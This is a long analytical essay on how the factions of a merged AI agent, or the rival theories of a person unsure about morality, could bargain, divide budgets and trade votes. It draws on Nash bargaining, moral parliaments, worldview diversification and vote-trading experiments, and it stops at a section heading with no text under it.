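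When there are only two options, a rule that ignores units gives the same result whichever faction has more at stake. Suppose that the long route is unavailable and the worst-case fallback applies. A lottery with probability q of cancellation scores q^0.6 × (1 − q)^0.4, which is highest at q = 0.6. The factions therefore agree to the 60–40 lottery again, even if one of them cares far more about power lines than about anything else. Greaves's slides, *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, give the example of a person who is 90% sure that eating meat is permissible and slightly preferable, and 10% sure that it is seriously wrong. If she maximised expected choiceworthiness, she would probably refrain. Under the Nash solution, with the random dictator lottery as the fallback, she eats meat with 90% probability. Stakes affect the result only when the factions have other options or issues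 to trade against this one.

Greaves also points out that the rule gives almost no guidance if the person has any credence in a theory that values all outcomes equally. No outcome is a gain for that theory, so every product is zero. A merged agent could leave an indifferent faction out of that decision, since the faction has no reason to block any option.

### Tossing a coin for the whole budget

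Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe James, a donor who is unsure whether reducing poverty or helping animals does more good per pound. Many people in his position want to split the money. If each theory's utility is proportional to the amount its cause receives, maximizing a weighted sum almost always means giving everything to one cause. With the worst-case fallback, the Nash solution can be to split the money in proportion to his credences.

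But the Nash rule rates a lottery for the entire sum as highly as a split. If James's credences are 60% and 40%, a 60–40 split gives the theories utilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and so does a lottery that sends all the money to one cause with those probabilities. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy to toss a weighted coin. They argue that the rule is risk-averse about which theory wins, but not about how events turn out. Suppose two theories have equal credence. One option has a utility of 2 on the first theory and 1 on the second. Another tosses a coin to decide which theory gets 2 and which gets 1. The expected totals are the same, but the Nash product is about 1.41 for the first option and 1.5 for the coin toss. For the same reason, an option that is a gamble between a very good and a very bad outcome according to every theory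 can score as well as one that is safe according to all of them.

They consider the defence that if many donors tossed coins, the total would be close to a proportional split anyway. They reply that this solves a coordination problem between donors, whereas the question was what one uncertain person should do. The defence works better for a merged agent that makes many similar decisions. If it held separate 60–40 lotteries for a thousand equal budgets, the forest faction would very probably win between 57% and 63% of the money.

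The objection is also weaker for factions than for James, because a faction's utility function already includes its attitude to risk. If each faction's utility were the square root of its share of the money, the 60–40 split would give them utilities of 0.77 and 0.63, while the lottery would give them expected utilities of only 0.6 and 0.4, so the solution would be the split. If their utilities are proportional to money, both factions are indifferent between the split and the lottery.

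### The independence axiom

Under the independence axiom of ordinary decision theory, an option that is at least as good as another remains so when each is mixed, in the same proportions, with any third option. The Nash solution violates this axiom. Suppose the factions have equal weights and a fallback of (0, 0), and must either cancel the line or build the direct route. Each option has a product of zero, so they are equally good. By independence, they should remain equally good when each is mixed half and half with cancellation. But mixing cancellation with itself still gives a product of zero, while a coin toss between the direct route and cancellation gives a product of 0.5.

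In the 2019 draft of their paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't treat this as an objection in itself, because any rule that truly differs from maximising expected choiceworthiness must break at least one axiom of expected utility theory.

The violation creates a practical problem for a merged agent. Suppose it tosses the coin and cancellation wins. That outcome has a product of zero, while a fresh toss is worth 0.5. If the agent applied the rule again before acting, it would toss again, and the electricity faction would support this. The agent must therefore commit to the first result. A weighted-sum maximiser never faces this problem, because it never values a lottery above the lottery's best possible outcome.

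Two AIs might never agree to build an agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, however. If each AI could get 0.4 on its own, both would accept a merged agent that tosses a coin, since that is worth 0.5 to each. A weighted-sum maximiser with unequal weights would always choose the same side's favourite, and one with equal weights would have no reason to toss the coin. This is an example of a problem Dai noticed in 2008, that two rational AIs will only merge into an agent that is not rational by the same standard.

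Hänni and Popper (2023), in *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty*, apply a theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955. If the decision-maker obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, and always weakly prefers an option when all the theories do, it must maximise one fixed weighted sum of their utilities. The Nash solution meets all these conditions except the independence axiom. In any single decision it picks a Pareto optimal point, which maximises some weighted sum, but the weights change from one decision to the next. Hänni and Popper's example has two theories with equal credence and a fallback of (0, 0). When the options are worth (1, 0) and (0, 1), the solution maximises u₁ + u₂. When they are worth (2, 0) and (0, 1), it maximises u₁ + 2u₂. An agent that settles each decision separately therefore trades the first theory's utility against the second's at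 different rates. Bargaining over two choices together can also give a different answer from bargaining over each alone, a related fault that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard as more serious.

### Equalising the spread

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt compare bargaining with a version of expected choiceworthiness that rescales each theory's values so that they are equally spread out over the available options, then adds them up. The measure of spread could be the range from worst to best or the standard deviation. Like bargaining, this method doesn't need a judgement about which theory's stakes are really larger.

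The two approaches even share a weakness, as completing the arithmetic in one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples shows. Abdullah awards grants and has four applications. He is split, we'll assume equally, between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans.

| Application | All species count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
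| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Local eradication of a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Nobody would fund the migraine research, because the cash transfers are better on both views, but including it as an option changes which project wins. Without it, the worst-case fallback is (10, 0). Eradicating the disease then gains 5 and 9, for a product of 45 (leaving out the equal exponents), while cash and leaflets both score zero. With the research included, the fallback drops to (−50, 0), and cash beats eradication by 60 × 10 = 600 to 65 × 9 = 585. Rescaling each theory's values to run from 0 to 1 and adding them gives the same reversal. Eradication beats cash by 1.4 to 1 without the research and loses by 1.83 to 1.86 with it.

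Both methods can be fixed by calculating the fallback or the spread from only the Pareto optimal options. A merged agent would need this fix, because otherwise a faction that could propose options might improve its share by proposing something its partner would hate.

In the 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness. They objected to how it treats gambles and to its giving different answers depending on whether choices are made jointly or separately. The strongest consideration in its favor was that it is somewhat less prone to fanaticism. In the abstract of the version published in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* in 2024, they instead call it an open question which of the two is superior.

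Kaczmarek and colleagues favour bargaining, partly because they share the doubts about measuring very different theories on one scale. They also argue that a person torn between moral theories should look for the best compromise, whereas maximising expected choiceworthiness means choosing the best gamble. The second argument is stronger for a merged agent, because its factions want different things and are not uncertain about anything.

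Equalising the spread of the factions' utilities still has a practical advantage if the agent does it once, over a wide range of possible decisions, and then keeps that scale. The agent then maximises a weighted sum of the utilities, trading them at a constant rate. If it recalculated the spread for every decision, the rate would vary, as it does under Nash bargaining.

The weights need to stay fixed too. *Accounting for Context* (2026) proves that when credences depend on context, maximising expected choiceworthiness can violate the weak Pareto condition, under which an option should win if every theory prefers it. Suppose one theory values option A at 2 and option B at 1, while another values A at 10 and B at 9. Both prefer A. But if the first theory gets 90% of the weight when the agent evaluates A and 10% when it evaluates B, A totals 2.8 and B totals 8.2, so B wins. Nash products go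 wrong here in the same way.

### Do people prefer the largest sum or the largest product?

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested whether maximizing the sum of each group's benefits or their product better matches people's idea of a good compromise. They asked American adults to advise a local health department choosing among three proposals that affected three equal-sized groups. The proposals would shorten waits or journeys, cut the cost of visits, or lengthen lives. For example, one proposal might save $1 a visit for one group and $101 for each of the others, while another saved everyone $51. The first has the larger sum (203 against 153), and the second has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201).

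In the main set of scenarios, each benefit was 1, 51 or 101 units. The two rules disagreed in 162 of 19,657 possible scenarios, and the researchers used 18 of these. One group of 102 participants saw only the numbers. Three other groups of the same size also saw a chart in which the area of the bars showed the sum, a chart in which the volume of a box showed the product, or both charts.

When different proposals had the largest product and the largest sum, people who saw only the numbers chose the one with the largest product in 116 of 216 responses (54%) and the one with the largest sum in 37 (17%). Random guessing would have given each about 33%. With charts, the share choosing the largest product rose to between 67% and 76%, even among people who saw only the chart designed to display sums. The answers without charts were noisy, however. In control scenarios where one proposal had both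 the largest product and the largest sum, only 42% of responses without charts chose it, compared with 64% to 76% with charts.

Moore and colleagues tested whether participants were simply choosing the most equal proposal by comparing the product with a sum that includes a penalty for inequality. At every penalty strength where the two rules disagreed, participants preferred the proposal with the higher product. They also preferred it to the proposal that most benefited the worst-off group. But participants were judging other people's gains as outsiders, and no group could walk away. The experiment therefore supports the product as a standard of fairness, but does not show whether factions with something at stake would reach it by bargaining.

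The choice between the rules may rarely matter in practice. Moore and colleagues applied both to three existing collections of moral and social judgements and counted disagreements between the rules in 0.7% to 1.5% of cases.

They also gave the scenarios to language models, describing the calculations in words instead of showing charts. GPT-4, the best performer, favoured the product over the sum even more strongly than people did. But in the main set of control scenarios, where both rules favoured the same proposal, it chose that proposal more often than chance only when the prompt described how to calculate the product. These models are now several generations old, so the results are weak evidence of how current ones would choose. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) has since argued that AI systems should be guided by what the affected parties would agree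 to.

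## Could each faction simply be given its own budget?

Under the Nash bargaining solution, every faction has to accept every settlement, and the terms depend on what would happen if the talks failed. Both problems are smaller if the factions divide the agent's resources before they start to bargain. Each faction then uses its share as it likes and makes deals only when it wants to.

Plant's *Wheeling and dealing* (2022) proposed this as a way to handle moral uncertainty and called it internal bargaining. A person imagines a sub-agent for each theory and gives it a share of her money and time that matches her credence in the theory. Lloyd worked out the rules in more detail the same year in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*. In a later paper in the journal *Ergo*, Patrick Kaczmarek, Plant and Lloyd call their version the Moral Marketplace Theory.

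In Lloyd's version, a theory with 40% credence starts out with 40% of the person's money, working hours and any debts. It can use its share in any way the person could. It can also swap resources with other theories, or exchange promises about how each will use its own, including promises about later decisions. A deal goes ahead only if every theory involved expects to gain.

### A donor with 60% and 40% credence

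Lloyd imagines a banker who plans to give away most of her earnings. She has 60% credence in a theory that ranks global health charities first and 40% in one that ranks climate charities first. Each theory ranks the other's top cause second. Suppose that, under each theory, giving £1,000 to its top cause is worth 5 points and giving £1,000 to the other cause is worth 1 point.

If she has £100,000 to give, the health theory spends £60,000 on health and the climate theory spends £40,000 on the climate. The health theory gets 60 × 5 + 40 × 1 = 340 points and the climate theory gets 60 × 1 + 40 × 5 = 260. They have nothing to trade, because moving £1,000 from one cause to the other gives one theory 4 more points and the other 4 fewer.

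Another charity might supply clean cookstoves, which reduce both indoor smoke and carbon emissions. If £1,000 spent on stoves is worth 4 points to each faction, both prefer to pool their budgets and buy stoves, though they might still argue about the terms.

| Use of the £100,000 | Health theory | Climate theory |
|---|---|---|
| No trade: £60,000 to health, £40,000 to climate | 340 | 260 |
| Nash solution: everything to cookstoves | 400 | 400 |
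| Lloyd's solution: £86,700 to cookstoves, £13,300 to health | 413 | 360 |

Kaczmarek and colleagues choose among the possible deals with the Nash bargaining solution, using the original split as the disagreement point. Lloyd uses a rule called Position Maximin, which considers only the deals that are Pareto optimal and leave nobody worse off than with no trade. Each party scores a deal by the fraction of these deals that it doesn't prefer to that one, and the rule picks the deal whose lowest score is highest. In this example, that is the midpoint of the range. Unlike the Nash solution, the rule also works for theories that violate the axioms of expected utility theory.

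As with the deal over the power line, one faction can gain by breaking the trade after the other has kept its side. If the health theory takes its £60,000 back after the climate theory has paid for stoves, it gets 460 points instead of 400, and the climate theory gets 220, less than it had without a deal. Lloyd assumes that something enforces the contracts. A merged agent could use a joint account that buys stoves only once both factions have paid in and otherwise returns the money. A faction that held back would then get only the 340 or 260 points it had without a deal.

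### Does a division last longer than a joint decision?

Separate budgets probably work for causes that don't affect one another. Once the forest and electricity factions have their budgets, neither needs the other's consent to spend, so there is no vote to reopen. If talks about a trade fail, each carries on with its own plans, so the bargaining has a feasible fallback. A third faction with 1% of the money can refuse to join a project, but it can't stop the other two from paying for it, as it could under a rule requiring unanimity.

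A theory that is indifferent between options also causes no trouble here, as it did for the Nash product. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe George, who could spend his savings on a new car or on bed nets. He is fairly confident in a common-sense morality that permits either, but has some credence in the philosopher Peter Singer's view that he must give the money away. Singer's view controls only its own share of the savings. The common-sense view may add its share to the donation or buy the car, and either choice is acceptable.

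But the budgets only last if the stronger faction respects them. Plant considers whether a theory with more credence might overpower a weaker one. He argues that it usually wouldn't, because the weaker theory also owns part of the person's future resources and could refuse to cooperate later. That threat is weak if the stronger faction can seize those future resources too. The designers of a merged agent would therefore need to prevent the factions from voting to change the division.

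They would also have to choose between dividing the resources once and dividing them again every year. Suppose the forest faction starts with £60 million and spends it immediately, while the electricity faction invests its £40 million at 5% a year. After 20 years the electricity faction has £106 million and the forest faction has nothing. The forest faction would now like a new division, although it agreed to the first one and got what it paid for. Pooling the money and dividing it again each year would prevent this, but it would also penalize saving. If the electricity faction set aside £10 million, £6 million of it would go to the forest faction.

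### When one faction's spending harms another

Budgets work less well when the factions' projects interfere with each other. In an example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, Jane divides her credence equally between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to create people. Giving all her money to a fertility charity would be worth 10 to the utilitarian side and −10 to the anti-natalist side. Giving it all to a contraception charity would reverse these numbers, and spending it all on bed nets against malaria would be worth 3 to each side. If each side spends half the money on its favourite charity, the charities' effects cancel out and both sides get zero. If they instead sign a contract to spend all the money on nets, each side gets 3.

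Plant thinks such a deal may fail if the sides are very unequal. A side with £1,000 might prefer to ignore a rival with £1 and let it undo a little of the work. But the two could still agree to withdraw £1 each from their own campaigns. The balance between the campaigns would stay the same, and £2 would go to something they both value.

Harm that runs in one direction is harder to deal with, because dividing the money doesn't settle what each faction may do with its share. Lloyd compares the theories to two people, one of whom knows embarrassing facts about the other. The victim has to pay for silence if the law allows gossip, but the gossip would presumably have to pay for permission if the law forbade it.

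Suppose the electricity faction can build its line through the forest for £10 million or around it for £13 million, and the forest faction would pay up to £8 million to keep the forest whole. If the electricity faction may build where it likes, the forest faction has to pay it at least £3 million to go around. If the forest faction has a right to an undamaged forest, the electricity faction will pay the extra £3 million, since permission to go through would cost at least £8 million. The line goes around the forest in both cases, but the starting rights determine which faction pays for the detour.

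Broad rights to build would also tempt the electricity faction to draw up destructive plans it doesn't want to carry out, so that its partner will pay it to drop them. Kaczmarek and colleagues rule this out by assuming that, without a deal, each theory spends its money as it thinks best. That is easy to assume of an imaginary delegate, but if a faction makes its own plans, someone would have to judge whether it would have built the line it threatened to.

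### Choices that cannot be divided

Some decisions involve nothing that can be divided. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a runaway trolley that will kill two people unless someone pushes a man called George in front of it. A person with 10% credence that she should push him must still either push him or not. Even when a resource can be divided, dividing it may be absurd. In another of their cases, a flood threatens ten giraffes in one mineshaft and twenty canaries in another. Two equally credible theories disagree about which shaft to block, but if each theory gets half the bricks, all the animals die.

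Lloyd's solution is to replace the budgets with a lottery in which each theory's chance of deciding equals its credence. The theories can make contracts before the draw. In the flood case, a coin toss between the two shafts is worth 15 to one theory and 7.5 to the other. Leaving both shafts open saves some of each species and is worth 16 and 8 respectively, so the theories agree to leave both open whoever wins.

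In the trolley case the factions have no deal to make, so a 10% chance of pushing George remains. One of the *Ergo* paper's three authors finds this plausible, and another finds it "wildly unattractive". The paper also offers a second version in which the lottery is only imaginary, as in Newberry and Ord's parliament.

It still gives the factions something they can trade. Suppose the merged agent must either cancel the power line or build it through the forest. If the factions can't agree, a lottery gives the forest faction a 60% chance of getting its way and the electricity faction a 40% chance. Getting its way is worth £10 million to the forest faction and £30 million to the electricity faction. The forest faction's 60% chance is worth £6 million to itself and £18 million to the electricity faction, so it should sell at any price in between. The side with more at stake gets its way and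 pays for it, and nobody has to compare the value of forests with that of electricity.

Factions can exchange time as well as money. Plant describes a student with 60% credence that reducing poverty is the priority and 40% credence that making AI safe is. She must choose a career and decide where to donate, but would achieve little by dividing her career between the two fields. If her career and her donations matter equally, she can work on poverty and give 80% of her donations to AI safety. AI safety then gets 40% of her combined effort and money, which matches her credence in it.

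### When opportunities change in value

A fixed yearly budget can be wasteful if a faction's best opportunities come in some years and not in others. Lloyd gives an example with two equally credible theories and 100 units of a resource to spend in each of two periods. The first theory's best option is available only in the first period, and the second theory's only in the second. If each controls half the spending in both periods, both finish with 750 points. If each instead controls all the spending in the period when its best option is available, both finish with 1,100.

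Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, argues against charities allocating a set sum to each cause every year. Such budgets imply that the relative value a donor places on each cause changes from year to year, so the donor may miss Pareto improvements. Trade between the causes could fix this, although finding the improvements would probably take more work to estimate and compare results.

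Factions also have a reason to break trades across time. In Lloyd's example, the first theory has already benefited from the trade when it is due to give up its half of the second period's resource. If it keeps that half for itself, it gets 1,150 points and its partner drops to 700. Signing over ownership of that half at the start would be safer, just as selling a vote is safer than promising one.

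### Why should the shares match the credences?

All three versions assume that a theory with 60% credence should own 60% of the resources, without deriving this from anything more basic. Credence must matter, but it could matter in other ways. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use it as an exponent in the bargaining formula, which doesn't always produce proportional shares. In Lloyd's example, the health theory is risk-averse, with a utility equal to the square root of health's share of the money. If the fallback is a random dictator lottery, Nash bargaining gives health only about half of the money.

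Lloyd counts that result against Nash bargaining, because he sees no reason why a theory should get less money because of its attitude to risk. His case for proportional shares rests largely on intuition, and so does Kaczmarek and colleagues' case. The intuition may not be reliable, since people don't always act in proportion to their confidence. Someone who is 60% sure of rain takes a whole umbrella. Lloyd also cites evidence that people split things too readily. Investors who are offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four-fifths of their savings into bonds, while similar investors who are offered one bond fund and four stock funds often put four-fifths into stocks. He replies that his own intuition about charity survives reflection better than such intuitions do.

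A merged agent avoids the objection because the original AIs agreed on its shares. If the forest AI brought 60% of the assets, it can keep control of 60%. But two AIs that merge and keep separate budgets still bear many of the trading costs that Dai hoped a merger would remove. They would benefit mainly because a single system can enforce contracts with fewer resources than two separate AIs can.

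### Worldview diversification

The best-known attempt to apply this idea comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, Karnofsky (2018) set out a plan to divide money into "buckets" that follow different worldviews. A worldview here combines moral values with debatable beliefs about facts and methods. The main ones were a long-termist view, which judges grants by their effect on civilisation's distant future, and two views concerned with nearer results, only one of which gave moral weight to animals.

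Open Philanthropy wanted to avoid a single measure of good done per dollar, because that would probably have sent almost all its money to one worldview. In its example, a funder has $100 million to divide between campaigns for cage-free hens and charities that help people. A rare opportunity then arises to help people at a thousandth of the usual cost. If a year of a hen's life counts for 0.5% of a human year, the hen campaigns still do more than twice as much good per dollar. A funder using a single measure would therefore reject the opportunity, while one with a budget reserved for helping people would take it immediately.

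In its 2018 plan, Open Philanthropy expected to recommend allocating at least 50% to long-termist work and about 10% to "straightforward charity", whose benefits are easy to explain. Each bucket would have its own standard for deciding whether to make a grant now or save the money. The size of each bucket would depend not only on credence in its worldview, but also on how much was at stake on that worldview and on deals the worldviews might make if they were separate agents. For instance, the long-termist bucket might get more money if the risk of civilisation collapsing rose above one level, and the others might get more if it fell below another.

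Open Philanthropy's "fairness agreement" goes further by honouring a deal that the worldviews never made but would have made earlier, when they knew less. Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes* compares this to friends who buy lottery tickets and agree beforehand to split any winnings. Under such an agreement, long-termist work gets more than its original share if the risks to civilisation turn out to be larger than anyone would have guessed before looking into them.

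This deals with changing opportunities, but makes the division easier to dispute. The friends know what they agreed to, whereas the terms of an imaginary deal depend on how much the parties are assumed to have known when they made it. A worldview that is about to lose money could always argue that a slightly better-informed version of itself would have asked for other terms. Open Philanthropy said it was "quite unsettled" about how to identify such agreements. Two AIs could avoid the guesswork by writing a real contract before they merge that states the conditions for moving money.

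Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025 (*2025 Letter from the CEO*, 2026). Its current policy, *Worldview Diversification*, has four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and one that includes animals. Coefficient Giving generally allocates money by how credible each worldview seems overall, without a precise formula. The policy has no provision for fairness agreements or for trades between worldviews. *Worldview Diversification* also says that smaller donors may reasonably concentrate on one area.

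The budgets can still change quickly. In December 2025, Coefficient Giving committed $175 million for 2026 to charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for cost-effective ways to improve global health. It later raised the sum to $1 billion because it expected much more money to become available for this kind of work. The increase didn't necessarily reduce another worldview's share, but no worldview had a veto either way, because the funders control the money and can change the division whenever they like.

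## Does vote trading between factions ever stop?

Separate budgets don't help when the whole agent has to take a single course of action, because the factions still need one another's votes. With two factions, the main danger to a deal is that one cheats. When there are three, the faction left out can also undermine the deal by offering one of the partners something better.

### Three factions and three options

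Newberry and Ord illustrate the problem with three equally credible theories. The first ranks the options A, B, C from best to worst, the second ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Two-thirds of the delegates therefore prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. This is the Condorcet paradox, and the circle of majority preferences is called a majority cycle.

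To see how a cycle affects bargaining, suppose an AI that aims to protect rivers joins the forest and electricity AIs, and each faction gets a third of the votes. The merged agent can build nothing, build a new dam, or run a power line through the forest, which would let it remove an old dam. The table gives each faction's best option a value of 1, its worst 0, and its second-best m, which lies between 0.5 and 1.

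| | Forest faction | Electricity faction | River faction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build nothing | 1 | 0 | m |
| Build a new dam | m | 1 | 0 |
| Build a line through the forest | 0 | m | 1 |

Under majority rule, any two factions can decide the outcome. Let m be 0.8, and suppose the forest and river factions agree to build nothing, which gives them 1 and 0.8 respectively. The electricity faction gets 0, so it offers to vote for the line if the river faction will do the same. That raises the river faction from 0.8 to 1 and the electricity faction from 0 to 0.8. The forest faction now gets 0, so it wins over the electricity faction by offering to vote for the dam. This leaves the river faction with 0, so it proposes to the forest faction that they build nothing, which was the original deal.

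Agreeing on a lottery between the options doesn't end the bargaining either. A lottery with equal chances would give each faction an expected value of (1 + m)/3, or 0.6. Because m is more than a half, any two factions can both do better by choosing the option that one ranks first and the other second.

A lottery with unequal chances fails too. With m at 0.8, the electricity and river factions prefer a guaranteed line to the lottery unless the dam is at least four times as likely as building nothing. The forest and electricity factions prefer a guaranteed dam unless building nothing is at least four times as likely as the line. The forest and river factions prefer a guarantee that nothing is built unless the line is at least four times as likely as the dam. No lottery can meet all three conditions, because together they require the dam to be at least 64 times as likely as itself.

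Newberry and Ord call this kind of inconsistency a major theoretical defect of moral parliaments, but they also think that avoiding fanaticism almost requires accepting it.

### The same factions with a lottery

Under proportional chances voting, two factions can't overrule the third, because it still controls a third of the winning probability. If every faction votes for its favourite, each option has a one-third chance of winning and each faction's expected value is 0.6. Suppose the electricity and river factions both vote for the line instead. The river faction's expected value rises to 0.93, but the electricity faction's falls to 0.53, because it has exchanged a one-third chance of an outcome it values at 1 for a one-third chance of an outcome it values at 0.8.

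The electricity and river factions can't both gain by using their votes differently. For each percentage point of probability that moves from the dam to the line, the electricity faction loses 0.002 and the river faction gains 0.01. Moving a point back does the reverse, so one of them always loses. Votes for building nothing can't compensate for the loss, because the electricity faction likes that option least. The other two pairs are in the same position.

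All three factions together can't improve on the lottery either. The values in each row of the table add up to 1 + m, or 1.8, and so do the factions' expected values under any lottery. The three factions therefore can't all get more than 0.6.

This example doesn't prove a general result. Suppose there was a fourth option, a smaller dam worth 0.95 to the forest and electricity factions and 0 to the river faction. If the first two could bind themselves to vote for it, the forest faction would get 0.63, the electricity faction would get 0.90, and the river faction would drop to 0.33. Without a binding promise, the forest faction could get 0.65 by going back to its favourite, so the deal would collapse.

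The result also depends on the agent actually holding the lottery. If the agent secretly picks the option with the most votes, as in Bostrom's version, three equal blocs tie and any two that combine will win. Factions that discovered this would have the same incentives as under majority rule, and the bidding would start again.

### Trades that leave everyone worse off

When several issues are up for a vote, factions can also trade votes across them. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in 1962 that such trading would make majority cycles disappear. William Riker and Steven Brams replied in 1973 with an example in which trading hurts everybody. *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (Casella and Macé, 2020) sets out the example in full.

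Three voters decide on six proposals. A proposal that passes is worth 3 to one voter, 2 to another and −4 to the third, and one that fails is worth 0 to everyone. Each voter opposes two of the six. Without trades, every proposal passes by two votes to one, and each voter gets 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 − 4 − 4 = 2.

Suppose the three factions are the voters. The electricity and river factions each oppose a proposal that the other mildly supports. They swap votes, and both proposals fail. Each gives up a proposal it valued at 2 and avoids a loss of 4 from the other, for a net gain of 2. The forest faction valued both proposals at 3, so it loses 6. The other two pairs then make similar trades.

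| | Forest faction | Electricity faction | River faction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trades, all six proposals pass | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Electricity and river factions trade | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| Forest and electricity factions trade | −2 | 6 | −2 |
| Forest and river factions trade | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each faction gains 4 from its two trades but loses 6 from the trade between the other two, for a net loss of 2. No pair can now gain by trading again. All three would benefit from cancelling every trade, but each pair would then have a reason to trade again.

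Casella and Macé point out that the electricity and river factions could instead have followed their first trade with another between themselves, over two more proposals. That would leave them with 5 each and the forest faction with −8. Trading would then stop, because no further trade, whether between two factions or all three, would benefit everyone taking part. But the forest faction would have been much better off if nobody had traded.

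A stricter voting rule doesn't necessarily prevent the paradox. Uslaner and Davis (1975), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, found that it also arises when proposals need unanimous support.

### Do profitable trades imply a majority cycle?

Koehler (1975) argued in *Vote Trading and the Voting Paradox* that the preferences that make vote trading possible are the same ones that produce majority cycles. Miller showed in *Logrolling, Vote Trading, and the Paradox of Voting* that the connection is close with three voters but weak in general.

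The argument assumes that preferences are separable, meaning that what a voter wants on one issue doesn't depend on how the others turn out. If a package of decisions goes against the majority on some issue, most voters would prefer the same package with that issue reversed. So the only package that can beat every other in a majority vote is the one in which the majority gets its way on every issue, which is also the outcome if nobody trades. Among three voters, any two who trade are a majority, so if both prefer their trade to the no-trade package, the trade beats it. Then no package beats all the others, so there must be a cycle.

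In a larger group, two traders may be a minority who succeed only because everyone else keeps voting as before. Their trade can be profitable even if one package beats all the others. Miller concludes that the connections between such trades and majority cycles are "generally tenuous and indirect". The connection is close, however, in a merged agent with three equal factions. If two of its factions can profit from a trade under majority rule, some other package will appeal to the third faction and one of the traders.

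### When does trading reach a stable point?

Each trade changes which votes can affect the results, which creates reasons for new trades. Riker and Brams therefore suspected that trading might never end without limits on it. Casella and Palfrey (2019), in *Trading Votes for Votes. A Dynamic Theory*, proved that trading can always reach a stable point, where no one wants to trade further.

In their model, an odd number of voters with separable preferences decide a fixed list of yes-or-no proposals by majority vote. Trading votes works like exchanging paper ballots. A voter can't take back a traded ballot unilaterally, but its new owner can trade it again. The voters are shortsighted, judging each trade as if the vote came immediately afterwards, and a trade happens only if everyone in it gains. An allocation of votes is stable if no group can make another such trade.

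From any starting allocation of votes, at least one finite sequence of trades leads to a stable allocation. This holds for any number of voters and proposals, whichever groups are allowed to trade. If every available trade has some chance of happening at each step, trading eventually stops with probability one. If only pairs may trade, and they exchange only the votes needed to change results, every possible sequence of trades stops.

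The proof relies on what Casella and Palfrey call a voter's score. This is the number of votes she holds on each issue multiplied by how much she cares about the result, added up over all issues. When a single vote would change each result, a trade can benefit both voters only if each gives up a vote on an issue she cares about less for one on an issue she cares about more, so both scores rise. The number of votes is limited, so scores can't rise forever and trading must eventually stop. But a higher score doesn't mean that a voter is better off. In Riker and Brams's example, every faction's score rises from 18 to 22, while the value it gets from the decisions falls from 2 to 0.

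Larger groups can still trade in circles. In one of Casella and Palfrey's examples, four of seven voters each have a project, worth 2 to its owner and −1 to each of the other three owners. The remaining three voters like all the projects, so every project passes by four votes to three and each owner gets 2 − 3 = −1. The owners then trade votes so that all four projects fail, which gives each of them 0. Two owners trade back to revive their own projects, which gives them 1 each and the other two −2. The other two then do the same, which returns all four to −1 with the same reason to trade again. The voters would repeat this loop forever if they always traded in this order, but would eventually leave it if trades happened at random.

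If groups of any size may trade, a stable allocation always produces a Pareto optimal result, because otherwise all the voters together could make one more trade. But most voters may prefer a different result. In another of Casella and Palfrey's examples, with five voters and three proposals, a majority prefers passing all three proposals to any other result, but only one passes after three trades.

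An allocation is also stable if one voter holds a majority of the votes on every issue, since no trade could improve her position and nobody else can change a result. Factions that could buy votes with their separate budgets might reach such an allocation. Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey (2012), in *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes*, analysed a market for votes on a single issue. In the equilibrium they found, if anyone trades, one voter ends up with enough votes to dictate the result.

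Some of the theorem's assumptions don't fit a merged agent well. The agent could make trades binding by transferring ballots, but its decisions won't always be separable. For example, whether the electricity faction wants the power line may depend on whether the agent is building the dam. The list of proposals will also grow as new decisions arise.

Planning ahead can make it harder for factions to stop trading votes. Casella and Macé describe a version of the model in which voters judge a trade by the final result of the whole chain of trades. In some cases, no sequence of trades then leads to a stable allocation of votes.

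### Vote trading in the laboratory

Casella and Palfrey (2017), in *Trading Votes for Votes*, tested the theory on 85 Columbia University students in committees of five. Students earned money when their side won an issue, and everyone could see how much each issue was worth to the others. A student could offer a vote on one issue for a vote on another. The market closed after two or three minutes, or later if trading continued, and a computer then cast all the votes. The experiment used three sets of values, one with two issues and two with three. For each set, the theory predicted a single stable allocation of votes, two to four trades away from the starting one.

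The final allocation was stable in 76% of rounds with two issues, and in 64% of rounds with each of the three-issue sets. More than 80% of final allocations were at most one trade from stable. The groups finished closer to stability than simulated traders who swapped votes at random. The theory also predicted which voters would gain or lose votes on each issue, and the average change was in the predicted direction in all 29 cases.

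The theory predicted individual trades less well. It requires each trade to benefit both traders immediately, but only 17% of trades did so with two issues, and 26% and 18% did in the two sets with three issues. Random trading would have produced between 1% and 3%, so the students were evidently looking for gains. But more than 40% of trades in every set changed neither trader's earnings. Many students collected votes on issues they cared about even when those votes made no immediate difference, perhaps as insurance against later trades by others.

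This stockpiling may explain some of the stability, because extra votes on the winning side make a result harder to overturn. In every set, the most common result was the one that would have occurred without trading. Foresight explains little, since fewer than 10% of trades led to a final result that both traders preferred to the one in place when they traded. In the published version of *Trading Votes for Votes*, Casella and Palfrey (2021) again found more support for the predictions about final allocations than for those about individual trades.

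The students could not break a trade or add an issue, so their behaviour suggests that trading tends to settle when trades are enforced and the list of issues is short and fixed. Factions that can raise new issues have more ways to upset an agreement.

### Who would set the agenda?

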